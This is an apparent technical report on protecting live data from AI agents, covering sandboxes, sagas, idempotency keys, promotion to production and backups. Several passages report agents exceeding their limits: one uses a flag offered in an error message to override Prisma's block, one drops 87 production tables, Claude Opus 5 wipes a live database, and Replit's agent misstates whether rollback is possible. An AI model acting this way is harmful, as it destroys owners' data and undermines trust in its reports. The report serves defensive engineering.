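The average risky task took 25.6 seconds without Cordon. With Cordon, it took 31.4 seconds when a reviewer approved every request and 23.6 seconds when the reviewer rejected risky ones. Not counting the wait for approval, Cordon made tasks about a quarter faster. Chen and colleagues attribute the speedup to Cordon cutting long unsafe runs short, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the runs with every request approved used the fewest tokens.

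Cordon can check whether the agent is allowed to buy a ticket, but not whether the airline will sell one. If the trip's hotel, card, airline and email requests all wait in the outbox, the airline can't refuse the ticket until Cordon has started releasing them, and by then the card payment may have gone through.

### Compensating actions and sagas

If an effect has already happened, the agency can try to offset it. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed a systematic way to do this for databases. A long transaction ties up data that other users need, so they split it into a series of short ones, which they called a saga. Other work can run between the short transactions. The database guarantees that either all the short transactions complete or compensating transactions amend what the saga has already done.

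Each step T therefore needs a compensating action C. If the fifth step of the trip fails, the full sequence is:

T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄, C₄, C₃, C₂, C₁

The compensating actions run in reverse because later steps often depend on earlier ones. For example, a program that has created a customer and then an invoice usually has to delete the invoice first. Suppose the hotel charges $40 for cancelling:

| Step | Compensating action | What remains |
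|---|---|---|
| Reserve the hotel | Cancel the room | The $40 fee |
| Hold a seat | Release the seat, if the hold hasn't expired | Nothing |
| Charge $900 | Refund $900 | The fee for processing the payment |
| Email a confirmation | Email a correction | The customer has read both emails |

Stripe doesn't return its original processing fee after a refund. If that fee was 3%, the agency loses $27 on the payment and $40 on the room, or $67 in total. The refund may also be delayed, because Stripe holds a card refund as pending if the agency's balance is too low to cover it.

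Strict reverse order is also flawed here because it sends the correction email before making the refund, so the email could promise a refund that then fails. The agency would do better to make the refund first and write to the customer once it knows the outcome.

The travel agency may not want to reverse everything, though. If the customer would accept a later flight, cancelling the hotel wastes $40. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) presents a saga system for groups of agents that records which bookings depend on which. After a failure, the system cancels the affected bookings and replans only that part of the trip. Its example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne, with two flights, two hotels and a train. The system stores confirmation numbers, prices and cancellation deadlines outside the agents' memory, so a cancellation can still go ahead if the agent that made the booking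 is no longer available. This would also keep the agency from losing the hotel's confirmation number in a rollback.

Chang and Geng tested this in March 2025 on planning puzzles rather than real bookings. In one puzzle, a family had to get home for Thanksgiving dinner after a flight delay. Claude 3.7 on its own sent the host out while the turkey was in the oven, despite a rule that someone must stay at home. SagaLLM's separate checking agents are meant to catch such mistakes. The puzzles provide some evidence for keeping important facts outside a model's memory, but little evidence about compensation, because cancelling an entry in a plan costs nothing and always works.

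### Planarian: restoring both sides together

Compensating actions can leave the sandbox and the outside services inconsistent. Suppose an agent cleans up records in a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. If the agent's owner restores only the sandbox, the report disappears but the changes remain, and if the owner reverses only the changes, the report describes changes that are no longer in the database.

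*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reverses both changes inside the sandbox and the effects of remote requests. Planarian saves the sandbox's files and running programs, much as DeltaBox does, and records how many remote requests the agent has made so far. To roll back, it stops the sandbox, runs a compensating action for each remote request made since that save, starting with the most recent, and then restores the files and programs.

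The agent's remote requests go through a proxy, a program between the agent and the service. Before a database command runs, the proxy adds one command that saves the rows about to change and another that records the keys of the affected rows. All three commands form a single transaction, so the change can't take effect without the record needed to reverse it. If the agent deletes 200 customers, the proxy can restore them, and it can use the recorded keys to delete any customers the agent added.

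So far, Guo and colleagues have built this only for SQL, the language of most databases. Planarian refuses any request that it can't make reversible, so it wouldn't send the travel agency's email. This is safe, but the agent couldn't finish the booking. Someone could add refunds and hotel cancellations to the proxy, though some fees would remain, as in any saga.

Planarian also assumes that nobody else is changing the agent's part of the remote service, so a rollback could overwrite a colleague's later work there.

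Planarian added 1% to the completion time of nine system administration tasks, less than 3% for 16 software configuration tasks, and 3% for 50 database tasks in which it restored both the sandbox and the database. Like DeltaBox, it does much of its saving while the agent waits for the language model. The researchers measured the overhead by replaying recorded tool calls, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't show how agents behave after a rollback.

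Guo and colleagues also let an agent return to earlier points in three games. Within 100 steps, its best score in Mario was 15 times its best without Planarian. In Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft, the scores were 1.4 times as high. Rollback doesn't account for the whole gain, because taking snapshots without allowing rollback also raised the scores somewhat, perhaps because the pauses changed the games' timing. The results support letting agents explore from saved states, but the games had no outside services to repair, so only the database tasks tested reversing remote changes.

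### Preventing duplicate requests

If the connection drops just after the agent charges the card, the agent has no confirmation that the payment went through. If it tries again, the customer may be charged twice, for a total of $1,800.

Payment companies prevent duplicate payments with an idempotency key, a unique label that the sender attaches to a request. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, Stripe saves the result of the first request with a given key and returns the same result for later requests with that key, without making another payment. If the amount or another detail has changed in a later request, Stripe returns an error.

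Stripe may delete an idempotency key once it is at least 24 hours old, and a request that reuses a deleted key can create a second payment. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* therefore recommends retrying only within the first 24 hours. If the outcome is still unknown after that, the business should look up the payment before doing anything else.

Keys also don't reverse anything. When the airline refuses the ticket, the customer has still paid $900, though only once.

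A rollback can stop the keys from preventing duplicate payments. If the agency restores the agent to a point before the charge, the agent no longer has a record of the payment or its key. It makes a new key, and the bank treats the charge as a new payment. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated bank that rejected repeated references. The agent paid twice in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. The trials used one fairly small model and placed the restore point just before the payment, so the risk in ordinary use is probably lower, but the cause isn't specific to that setup. *ACRFence* also found reports of repeated or stale tool effects in all 12 agent frameworks it surveyed.

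The payment tool, not the agent, should therefore create the key. Stripe suggests deriving it from a lasting identifier, such as a shopping cart ID. The agency could use the booking number and the name of the step, so that a deposit and a final payment get different keys. If a restored agent charges the same booking again, the tool would produce the same key and Stripe would return the saved result. If the agent has since chosen a cheaper hotel and tries to charge $870, Stripe returns an error, and someone can find out about the first payment before making another.

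Many hotels and email providers don't accept such keys. For these, the tool can keep its own log outside the sandbox, writing an entry before each request and adding the reply afterwards. If the agent repeats the request, the tool returns the logged reply. If an entry has no reply, the outcome is unknown, so somebody has to check with the hotel.

Agent frameworks, the software that runs an agent's steps and saves its progress, don't reliably prevent duplicate actions. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested five of them and found that no two behaved alike. CrewAI's documentation says completed work won't run again, but it did after a restore. LangGraph avoided repeating completed work after a planned pause, but not after a crash. LlamaIndex Workflows warns developers that earlier work may run again and that they must make it safe to repeat.

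Khan also found that if several processes simultaneously resume a task that was paused for approval, each can carry out the approved step. In 36 of 40 test settings, every process did so. With ten processes, one click on "approve" could charge the customer ten times. Khan's fix makes each process claim the approval in a shared record before continuing, so only one can proceed. The tests used no language model, so the frameworks caused these duplicates and a better model would not prevent them.

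### What to tell the agent after a rollback

A rollback can leave the agent with wrong information in two ways. If the agent keeps its memory of the conversation, it may act as if files it created still exist. If the rollback also rewinds that memory, the agent may have no record of a payment that did happen.

After a rollback, Planarian keeps the agent's memory and adds a notice that the rollback has taken place, with a description of the restored state and a list of what happened in earlier attempts from that point. In Mario, this lets the agent try something other than the jump that just killed it.

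Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, prefer to keep failed attempts out of the agent's memory so that wrong intermediate conclusions don't mislead later steps. Their data analysis agent starts the next attempt with feedback on what went wrong, but not the full history. It scored 10.6% better than the best existing agents, but that figure covers the whole system, and neither paper tested its treatment of memory separately.

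The better choice probably depends on what the failed attempt did. The agent can safely forget most of an attempt that only produced a bad chart in the sandbox, but it has to know if the attempt charged a card. After the failed trip, it would be useful to notify the agent that the sandbox is back to its earlier state, the hotel has cancelled the room for $40, the $900 refund is pending, and the customer has received a confirmation and a correction.

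The tool log should supply these facts because the agent's own account is unreliable. Replit's agent, for example, was wrong about whether a rollback was possible. Compaction can also remove the notice from a long session, as it may have removed Yue's instruction to wait. The payment tool should therefore check its log before every charge, even when the agent has received the notice.

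## Moving an approved change into production

A sandbox stops protecting live data once someone moves the agent's work into production. After that, a mistake does the same harm as if the agent had made it there, and discarding the sandbox won't undo it.

### Code, structure and data

Code is the easiest thing to move into production because it consists of text files, which Git can compare and merge, and a team can reinstall the old version if the new one fails. Reinstalling the old version does not, however, undo any changes the new one made to the database.

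Changes to a database's structure, such as a new column, usually reach production as a migration, a file of commands that the database runs in order. Neon's *Move changes from a branch to production* recommends testing the migration on a branch and then running it on production. A migration that worked on the branch can still fail on live rows, and one that drops a column deletes the live values in it.

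Changed data is the hardest to promote, because customers keep changing the live version. Often nobody needs to promote it, since the rows in a sandbox are only test material. But Netlify, a web hosting company, describes cases where a team wants a branch's data to go live, such as records that someone spent time entering in the branch. If the sandbox held masked data, the owner has to promote the commands that made the changes rather than copy the agent's rows, which would overwrite real names with invented ones.

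### Why repeating the agent's steps can go wrong

Suppose that on Monday an agent working in its sandbox deletes every customer account that has never placed an order. A reviewer looks at the result and approves deleting the 412 accounts. By Friday, five of those customers have placed their first order, and 37 new customers have signed up but not ordered.

| What the owner runs on Friday | Accounts deleted | Problem |
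|---|---|---|
| The agent's original command | 444 | Nobody reviewed 37 of them |
| A deletion of the 412 reviewed accounts | 412 | Five now have orders |
| A deletion of the reviewed accounts that still have no orders | 407 | None |

The reviewer saw the original command, but it now selects different accounts. Asking the agent to redo the job is even riskier, because a model may generate different commands the second time.

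### Merging branches in Dolt and Neon

A database that can merge branches handles some of this automatically. The three-way merge described earlier for files also works on database rows, keeping the changes from both the sandbox and production. In an example from DoltHub's *Cell-level Three-way Merge in Dolt* (2020), one branch changes the population in a US state's row and the other changes the capital, so the merged row has both changes. If the branches put different values in the same cell, Dolt reports a conflict and leaves the decision to the user.

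Merging by cell can combine changes that make no sense together. Say a product is priced at $40 and should sell for $20. The agent adds a 50% discount in its branch, while a manager cuts the live price to $20. The merge finds no conflict, and the product sells for $10. Git4Data compares whole rows, so it would report a conflict here. Gou and colleagues let the user choose whether a conflict stops the merge, keeps the target's row or takes the branch's row. Stopping the merge is the safest default for production.

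A merge can also miss problems that span two tables. In the account example, the orders table has changed but the five customers' rows haven't, so a merge could delete the customers and leave their orders behind. Doltgres can catch this if the database has a rule that every order must belong to an existing customer. According to DoltHub's *Conflicts*, Doltgres won't commit such a merge until someone fixes the violations, even if no conflicts remain.

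DoltHub's 2025 article *Agents Need Branches* says that Neon's branches "cannot be diffed or merged". DoltHub competes with Neon, but it is right about merging. Neon's *Promote from dev to prod without conflict* confirms that the company deliberately offers no automatic merge because it thinks this would be unsafe and ambiguous. The discount example gives that view some support.

DoltHub is only partly right about comparison. Neon's *Schema diff* describes a tool that shows the structures of two branches side by side. Neon doesn't seem to have a similar tool for comparing rows, and Gou and colleagues, who also compete with Neon, say it has none. A user can link two branches and write a comparison query, but the query can be slow. On a 100 GB table with 1,000 changed rows, Git4Data found the differences in 0.19 seconds, while an ordinary query took more than five minutes.

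Dolt's merge has had limits too. DoltHub's *What Should Happen when there is a Schema Conflict?* (2024) corrected the company's earlier claim that users could resolve schema conflicts. Since 2025, users have been able to see conflicts before they attempt a merge (DoltHub, *Previewing Merge Conflicts*, 2025), which helps reviewers.

Neon's alternative is to replace production with a snapshot of the development database. Longoria (2025), in *Promoting Postgres Changes Safely From Multiple Environments to Production*, presents this as suitable even where production keeps receiving writes, but also warns that writes made after the production snapshot will be lost. In fact, the live database loses every write made to production since the development database was created. If a shop creates its development database on Monday, promotes it on Friday and takes 200 orders a day, about 800 orders will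 be missing. Neon keeps the old production state as a backup branch, so someone can copy the orders back. If the development data was masked, the live database also loses customers' real names. The method works well for a website whose content changes only in development, but badly for a shop.

### A procedure for promotion

A sound procedure doesn't depend on a particular database:

1. **Compute the difference.** Compare the sandbox with the state it started from, and list every added, changed and deleted row as well as any change in structure.
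2. **Check that only the intended rows changed.** For the account cleanup, a script can confirm that every deleted account had no orders and that no other table changed. An unexplained change to the price table should stop the promotion even if the task's tests pass.
3. **Rehearse on a fresh branch of production.** Run the change there and compute the difference again. This second list is the one to review, because it reflects Friday's data. The agent should have no access to this branch, which contains real customer records.
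4. **Get approval from someone with authority over the data.** They should approve an exact version of the change, which the agent can't edit afterwards.
5. **Apply the change with a credential that the agent does not hold.** A release program can run it as one transaction and cancel it if the affected rows differ from the approved ones.
6. **Keep a way back.** Take a snapshot just before the change, and separately save the old values of the affected rows. Restoring the whole snapshot would erase later orders, but someone can put the saved rows back on their own.

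If several agents have changes waiting, the owner should promote one at a time and rehearse the next on a new branch, since each promotion changes production. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) points out that agents' branches must eventually be reconciled with each other as well as with the original.

*GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a data analysis platform built around this kind of boundary. Agents work on branches, people approve the merge into production, and all the tables from one run become visible together or not at all. The researchers also found that a failed run leaves its half-finished branch open for debugging, and another agent can start from that branch and merge the inconsistent tables into production. The first step should therefore include checking where the branch came from.

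About one in 10,000 merge attempts on the platform produced a conflict. Its tables are generated by code, so conflicts arise only when two people or agents change the code at the same time. Conflicts are likely to be more common in a shop database, where customers' activity changes the data all day.

### Dropping a column that customers still use

In this example, a shop's customer table has a delivery-notes column that is empty when an agent gets its sandbox on Monday. The agent drops the column and adds a new one for courier instructions. Every test passes. On Tuesday another team adds a delivery-note box to the live checkout page, and by Friday 1,900 customers have filled it in.

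A reviewer who sees only Monday's diff will think the agent removed an empty column. If the owner promotes the change to production, the 1,900 notes disappear and the checkout page starts failing, because it still writes to the old column. Adding the column back stops the errors but doesn't restore the notes. Rehearsing the change on Friday's data first would reveal the notes.

The rehearsal alone doesn't solve the timing problem. The old code needs the old column and the new code needs the new one, and a team can rarely switch both at the same instant. PlanetScale's *Deploy requests now alert on potential unwanted changes* sets out a safer way to rename a column, which adds the new structure first and removes the old one last:

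1. Create the new column.
2. Change the application so that it writes to both columns.
3. Copy the old values into the new column.
4. Change the application so that it reads from the new column.
5. Stop writing to the old column.
6. Drop the old column.

At the shop, the third step should fill only empty cells so that it can't overwrite a newer note. Until the fifth step, both columns are up to date and the team can return to the old one without losing anything. The old column then goes stale, so it makes sense to wait a few days before the fifth step. An agent can prepare all six changes in a sandbox, but each is a separate release. For a small site, a few minutes of planned downtime may be less work.

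### Commands that belong in development

Some database commands that are useful on a disposable copy can destroy needed data on a live system. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes several from Prisma, a popular tool for managing databases from code. `prisma migrate reset` wipes the database so that a developer can start again, and older versions of Prisma suggested it whenever they reached a state they couldn't handle. `prisma db push` makes the database match the structure described in the code, and can delete data that no longer fits.

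Warnings may not help. When Prisma blocked a risky command because no person was present, its error message included the flag that would override the block. An agent trying to finish its task is likely to use that flag. In one case Madden cites, a request to add a single field ended with 87 dropped tables because the project's settings pointed to production.

To work out the next migration, Prisma also used a "shadow database", a scratch copy that it erased at the start of each run. Anyone who entered the production address in the shadow database setting would therefore erase production while only planning a change.

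Prisma 8 has no reset command and no shadow database. It records which version of the structure a database has, and won't run a migration that starts from a different version. This would stop many migrations aimed at the wrong database, but it wouldn't have saved the delivery notes, because the customers changed the data but not the structure. Prisma 8 also labels each operation as additive, widening, data or destructive, so a release program can hold the destructive ones for approval.

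Madden calls these disasters tool failures rather than agent failures. That is a fair criticism of the error messages, but the agent also had a credential for production. Madden concedes that no tool can stop an agent with that credential from connecting directly. In July 2026 Prisma was planning a service that would test a migration on a copy of production, take a backup and then apply the migration itself. The agent would have a token for requesting migrations but not a database password.

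### What Replit's publishing rule leaves exposed

Replit's agent cannot modify the production database, but publishing applies the structural changes it made in development. Since the Lemkin incident, Replit has added checks to this step that cover much of the procedure above. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the publishing screen flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try the app on a migrated copy of production, and applies the changes only after the user approves them.

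The user still has to understand what they are approving, and trying the migrated copy is optional. Column renames by the agent are especially risky, because Replit drops the column's data if the user doesn't confirm the rename when asked.

Publishing also doesn't copy triggers, which are commands the database runs automatically when data changes. If the agent adds a trigger that saves a copy of each deleted order, the trigger will work in development but be missing from the live app.

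The largest gap is probably the code, because the agent writes the app and the published app has its own credential for the production database. If the agent includes a start-up script that empties a table and refills it with sample records, the script is harmless in development but deletes live rows after publishing. The data is lost even though the agent follows the rule and never touches production itself. Replit scans the app before it goes live, but describes the scan as a search for security problems such as unsafe dependencies and exposed secrets, so it may not catch an ordinary deletion.

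The protection also applies to databases that Replit manages. If a user has connected the app to an outside database with their own password, the agent may be able to write directly to live data.

Restoring a production database on Replit doesn't restore the app, according to *Production Databases*, an earlier version of Replit's documentation. The user has to roll back the app separately and publish it again, or the restored database may not match code that expects the new structure.

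### Objection: reviewers cannot keep up

Agents can propose changes much faster than people can read them. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review "provides no genuine assurance" and becomes a bottleneck as agents speed up, so other agents should review the code instead. Sheng and colleagues also expect verification to become the bottleneck soon.

Code review is a bottleneck. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Among those who could compare with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews and 22% found it easier. Reviews that were less thorough than the reviewer wanted became more common for 47% and less common for 19%. Developers were also more often unable to explain their own changes.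 The direction is clear, although these are self-reports from one company and the survey had a response rate of 9%.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code. It also cites research showing that many AI-generated changes get no review.

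AI review has not yet solved the problem. Newman and colleagues found that developers who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up, although most thought it made their reviews better and faster. This may be because heavy workloads led them to use it. But 54% of respondents said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, which is a poor basis for removing human reviewers altogether.

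Reviewers can save time by requiring more of a change before they start reviewing it. Among the non-AI measures in Newman and colleagues' survey, respondents most often rated having authors review their own work first as one of their two most helpful, followed by giving reviewers more context on a change's purpose. The 239 practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues wanted a limited scope, a reason grounded in the project, evidence beyond automatic tests, and a named person to look after the change once it was live. An agent can draft most of this, but its owner has to find someone to look after the change.

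Database changes are easier to sort for review than code changes, because a program can count the affected rows and detect deletions without understanding the purpose of the change. The median respondent in Newman and colleagues' survey spent six to ten hours a week on review. A reviewer with eight hours for 60 changes has eight minutes for each. If automatic checks and a rehearsal are enough for 50 of them, the reviewer has 48 minutes for each of the other ten.

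The sorting can't rely on labels alone. The earlier rule against shared email addresses deletes nothing but can still fail on live data, which the rehearsal would catch. A person should review changes that overwrite or delete live data, and if there are still too many to review carefully, the owner should promote fewer changes. In the $100,000 example, the expected loss rises from about $1 to $5 per action if hurried reviewers miss half the errors instead of a tenth.

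## Sandboxes compared with backups

A sandbox keeps an agent's mistakes from reaching live data. A backup is a copy, stored apart from the original, that its owner can use to restore live data after a mistake has reached it. A sandbox is often a copy too, but the agent is supposed to write to it, whereas nobody should write to a finished backup.

An owner who saves the old values before a promotion can use them to undo that one change. A backup must also allow recovery from damage that nobody planned for.

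### Recovery point and recovery time

Two measures describe how well a backup works. The recovery point is the moment to which the backup restores the data, so the owner loses any changes made after it. The recovery time is how long it takes to get the system working again. NIST advises organisations to set a target for each and notes that faster recovery costs more.

Suppose a shop takes 20 orders an hour, day and night, and backs up its database every day at 02:00. At 17:00 an agent deletes 5,000 customer accounts by mistake. Restoring the backup brings the accounts back but loses the 15 hours of writes since 02:00, including 300 orders. Had the agent made the mistake just before the next backup, the shop would have lost almost 24 hours of writes.

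A continuous log of changes reduces this loss to a minute or so. PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* explains how an owner can save this write-ahead log and combine it with a backup. The shop restores the 02:00 copy, then replays the log up to 16:59. How close it can get to the deletion depends on how promptly the log reaches safe storage. Supabase, which hosts PostgreSQL databases, sells this as an extra with a worst-case loss of two minutes, according to its *Database backups* page.

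If nobody notices the deletion until 18:00, customers will have placed another 20 orders. Returning the whole database to 16:59 would erase those orders, just as restoring a snapshot erases a colleague's later edits. Staff can export the orders first and put them back afterwards, but it is usually better to restore the old state into a second database and copy only the missing accounts into the live one.

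Either way, the restore takes time. If copying the backup takes 40 minutes and the server replays the log ten times as fast as the shop wrote it, replaying 15 hours of log takes another 90 minutes. A restore that starts at 18:00 then ends at 20:10 at the earliest. The shop could shorten the replay by making full backups more often.

### Why a replica copies a deletion

Snapshots and replicas don't protect against the same things as backups, though people often count them as backups. A snapshot usually sits on the same storage as the original. A copy-on-write snapshot or a database branch also shares its unchanged data with the original, so a fault that destroys the storage destroys both copies.

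A replica is a second running copy of a database, ready to take over if the first server fails. It stays current by applying each change in the original's log. A mistaken deletion is a valid entry in that log, so the replica deletes the same rows, usually within seconds. The documentation for Pigsty, a packaged version of PostgreSQL, therefore separates machine failures, which replicas handle, from wrong data, which requires a history of the data to repair.

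A delayed replica applies each change only after a set wait, such as eight hours. The shop could stop it at 16:59 and copy the accounts from there, if someone noticed the deletion before the wait was over.

| Copy | If the server fails | If an agent deletes rows | If an agent deletes the hosting account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot on the same storage | Helps only if the storage survives | Restores the state at the snapshot | Disappears too |
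| Replica | Takes over quickly | Deletes the same rows | Disappears too, if it is in that account |
| Delayed replica | Is too far behind to take over | Helps if someone notices within the delay | Disappears too, if it is in that account |
| Backup and log stored elsewhere | Restores the data, but slowly | Restores any moment the log covers | Survives |

### GitLab's missing backups in 2017

Backups were failing long before AI agents could delete data. GitLab, which hosts code for software teams, lost part of its database on 31 January 2017 and described the incident in detail in *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017).

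A surge in load had broken replication between the main database and its replica. To restart it, engineers had to empty the replica's data folder and copy everything across again. After several failed attempts, one engineer started emptying the folder on the main server by mistake. The engineer stopped the command after a second or two, but about 300 GB had already been deleted.

GitLab had several kinds of copy, and most were useless that night:

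- **Daily backups:** The storage folder was empty. The backup program was meant for an older version of PostgreSQL and stopped with an error each time. It sent warnings by email, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they lacked the required authentication.
- **Disk snapshots:** GitLab had not switched these on for its database servers, because it assumed the other backups were sufficient.
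- **The replica:** Engineers had already wiped it while trying to repair replication.
- **Snapshots for staging:** GitLab copied production into staging once a day, and the last scheduled copy was almost 24 hours old. By luck, an engineer had made another by hand about six hours before the deletion, to test something else.

GitLab restored the six-hour-old copy and lost roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The site was down for about 18 hours, mostly because staging used cheap disks that could send only about 60 megabits a second, or a terabyte in about 37 hours.

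The staging copy was also missing webhooks, which send automatic messages to other services. GitLab removes them from staging so that tests can't trigger them, and engineers had to recover them from a second copy of the snapshot. A well-prepared sandbox would make an even worse backup, because masking replaces customers' real names.

GitLab found that nobody had tested the backups because nobody was responsible for them. It then planned to test restores automatically and to assign an owner for data durability. GitLab has since set itself an eight-hour limit for recovering from a full database backup.

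### What makes a backup dependable against an agent

An agent with an administrator's credential can accidentally do much of the damage an attacker could do with the same credential, so advice on ransomware is a good guide. Guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) covers both online and offline backup copies.

A failure domain is the set of things that one fault or command can destroy together, and a backup is safer in a separate one from the original data. PocketOS's backups, for example, were on the volume that its agent deleted. A copy in another account, preferably with another company, is out of reach of most single commands. NCSC's *Offline backups in an online world* recommends keeping at least one backup disconnected at any given time, so that no incident can affect every copy at once.

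An agent that manages a database often has permission to manage its backups too, so the backups need protection from the agent's credentials. NCSC's *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* suggests refusing destructive requests from every customer account, including accounts used by software. Anyone who needs to delete a backup early then has to arrange it with the provider through a separate channel. Encryption keys need the same protection, because deleting the only key makes an encrypted backup unreadable.

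A backup should have a period during which nobody can delete it. At the strictest level of Australia's Essential Eight, a government set of basic security measures, even backup administrators can't change or delete backups during their retention period, according to Microsoft. A weaker option is soft deletion, where the provider hides a deleted backup but keeps it for a time. This helps only if somebody notices the deletion before that time runs out, so the NCSC recommends alerts for mass deletions, stopped backups and shortened retention periods. An agent told to reduce storage costs could easily shorten a retention period.

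Backups should be kept for a set length of time rather than up to a set number of copies. If a system keeps only the latest seven backups, and an agent stuck in a loop makes seven more after damaging the data, the damaged copies replace all the good ones.

The owner should regularly restore the latest backup to a separate server, check that the newest records are as recent as expected, start the application on it and time the whole process. The test should include stored files, which a database backup may leave out, as Supabase's *Database Backups* warns.

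Building sandboxes from backups can make testing the backups routine. If the program that prepares masked data begins each night by restoring the latest backup, a broken backup will stop it, and developers will notice the next morning that their sandboxes are out of date. GitLab's staging snapshots worked partly because people used them, while nobody had a reason to open the daily backups.

### The Supabase reset of July 2026

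On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wiped the production database of a developer's personal website, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). The developer had connected the agent directly to the live Supabase database and let it run commands and repair the database's structure unsupervised.

To compare that structure with the project's migration files, the agent ran a Prisma command that needs a shadow database, the scratch copy that Prisma erases each time, and gave it the production database's address. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that Prisma then emptied the live database and began rebuilding it from an outdated folder of migrations. The reset affected all 22 tables and removed nearly 130 records of software tools, the settings for 21 comparison pages, and the site's users and reviews. Two tables, for blog posts and access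 keys, disappeared because the old migrations didn't include them.

The agent soon stopped and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. This was more helpful than Replit's wrong advice about rollback, and early notice makes a restore easier. But the backups saved only part of the data. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content, partly from other sources, and had to repair and repopulate the site.

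Antipov doesn't explain what the backups lacked. Supabase's feature page lists automatic daily backups only for paid plans, kept for 7 days on the cheapest and up to 30 on the most expensive. A hobby project may therefore have only the backups its developer made manually.

A sandbox would have worked better here than even a perfect backup. The command is meant to erase a disposable database, so running it on one would have been an ordinary step in the task. With a perfect backup, the developer would still have had to take the site offline and restore the database.

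### The television season lost in October 2026

Another widely reported loss of 2026 probably didn't involve an agent. On 14 October, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server, and that the agent had deleted the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*. The premiere on the channel TV4 moved from 22 November to 2027.

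The claim about the agent came from unnamed sources. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* put it in the headline but also reported TV4's denial. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) called the claim disputed on the day it appeared.

The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* describes how TV4's explanation changed during that day. A spokesman first blamed a technical fault. The programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that no AI agent had acted on its own and that the main problem was Mastiff's failed backup. In the afternoon, TV4 announced that its investigation had found the cause to be human error rather than AI. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported the same finding five days later.

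Human error is the more likely cause, since a named executive and an investigation support it. Some doubt remains, because the investigation was very quick and TV4 has not published its details. Lists of AI accidents shouldn't present the case as established.

Nobody disputes that the backup failed. The raw footage survived and served as a backup with a very old recovery point. The editors could start again from it, but Aftonbladet's source put the lost work at several hundred days. A working backup of the edit would have saved the season whether a person or an agent deleted it, while a sandbox for agents would not have protected it from a person with access to the server.

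### Could good backups replace sandboxes?

GitLab's postmortem contains a good argument for relying on backups. The company decided to focus on recovery instead of preventing engineers from running certain commands, because a safer delete command protects against only one kind of accident. A tested backup protects against disk failures and mistakes by both people and agents, and most companies need one anyway.

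Backups also make a sandbox less valuable. In the cost model, a sandbox was worth up to $9 per action when an error on live data cost $100,000. If a reliable backup reduces that loss to $5,000, mostly downtime and staff time, the sandbox is worth about 45 cents per action. If one restore in ten fails, and each failure costs the full $100,000, the average loss is $14,500 and the sandbox is worth about $1.30 per action. For a site that can be offline for an afternoon without losing money, a good backup may be enough.

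Downtime is a bigger problem when a company has many agents. Suppose 50 agents each take 500 actions a day on live data, and one action in 10,000 is a destructive error, the same illustrative rate as before. That averages 2.5 destructive errors a day. If each one takes the shop offline for two hours and ten minutes, as in the earlier restore, the shop is closed for an average of more than five hours a day. Owners design backups for rare events, but an agent trying different solutions may ruin its copy several times in a single morning.

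Backups also protect poorly against slow damage. Suppose an agent tidies customers' addresses every night and removes the flat number from a few of them. Parcels start coming back, but nobody connects them with the agent for 45 days. If the shop keeps backups for 30 days, even the oldest contains two weeks of damage. An older backup would show the correct addresses, but restoring the whole database from it would discard more than six weeks of orders, so staff would have to repair individual rows. The NCSC gives the example of keeping daily backups for a month and monthly ones for a year, which would at least preserve the old addresses.

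A sandbox gives the owner a chance to catch the error earlier. If the agent had first tidied the addresses in a copy, comparing it with the original would have shown on the first night that flat numbers were disappearing. But a reviewer could still miss a few bad rows among thousands of harmless corrections.

Restoring a backup doesn't undo a data disclosure either. NIST treats contingency planning as a way to keep systems available and addresses confidentiality separately. Backups also increase the risk of disclosure, because each is another full copy of the customers' records, possibly including accounts the company has since deleted. A sandbox with well-masked data reduces what an agent can disclose.

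### Could good sandboxes replace backups?

Even a perfectly isolated sandbox covers only the work done inside it. A shop's customers place orders and change their addresses in production all day, and its staff correct records there. Production disks also fail, and attackers break in. The GitLab engineer was repairing replication between two live servers, which nobody could have finished on a copy.

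Some agents also have to write to live data. A customer service agent can practise refunds in a sandbox, but a real refund has to appear in the customer's account. If the agent marks 200 orders as refunded by mistake, the shop needs a backup of the earlier records to correct them. It also needs a backup if a reviewer mistakenly promotes a harmful change from the sandbox to the live data.

NIST prefers prevention to recovery where prevention is feasible and cost-effective, which favours sandboxes for work that an agent can do on a copy. But a small team with neither a sandbox nor a backup should set up a backup and test a restore first, because a backup also protects the data from damage by anyone or anything else. It should then set up a sandbox before giving an agent any tool that can write.
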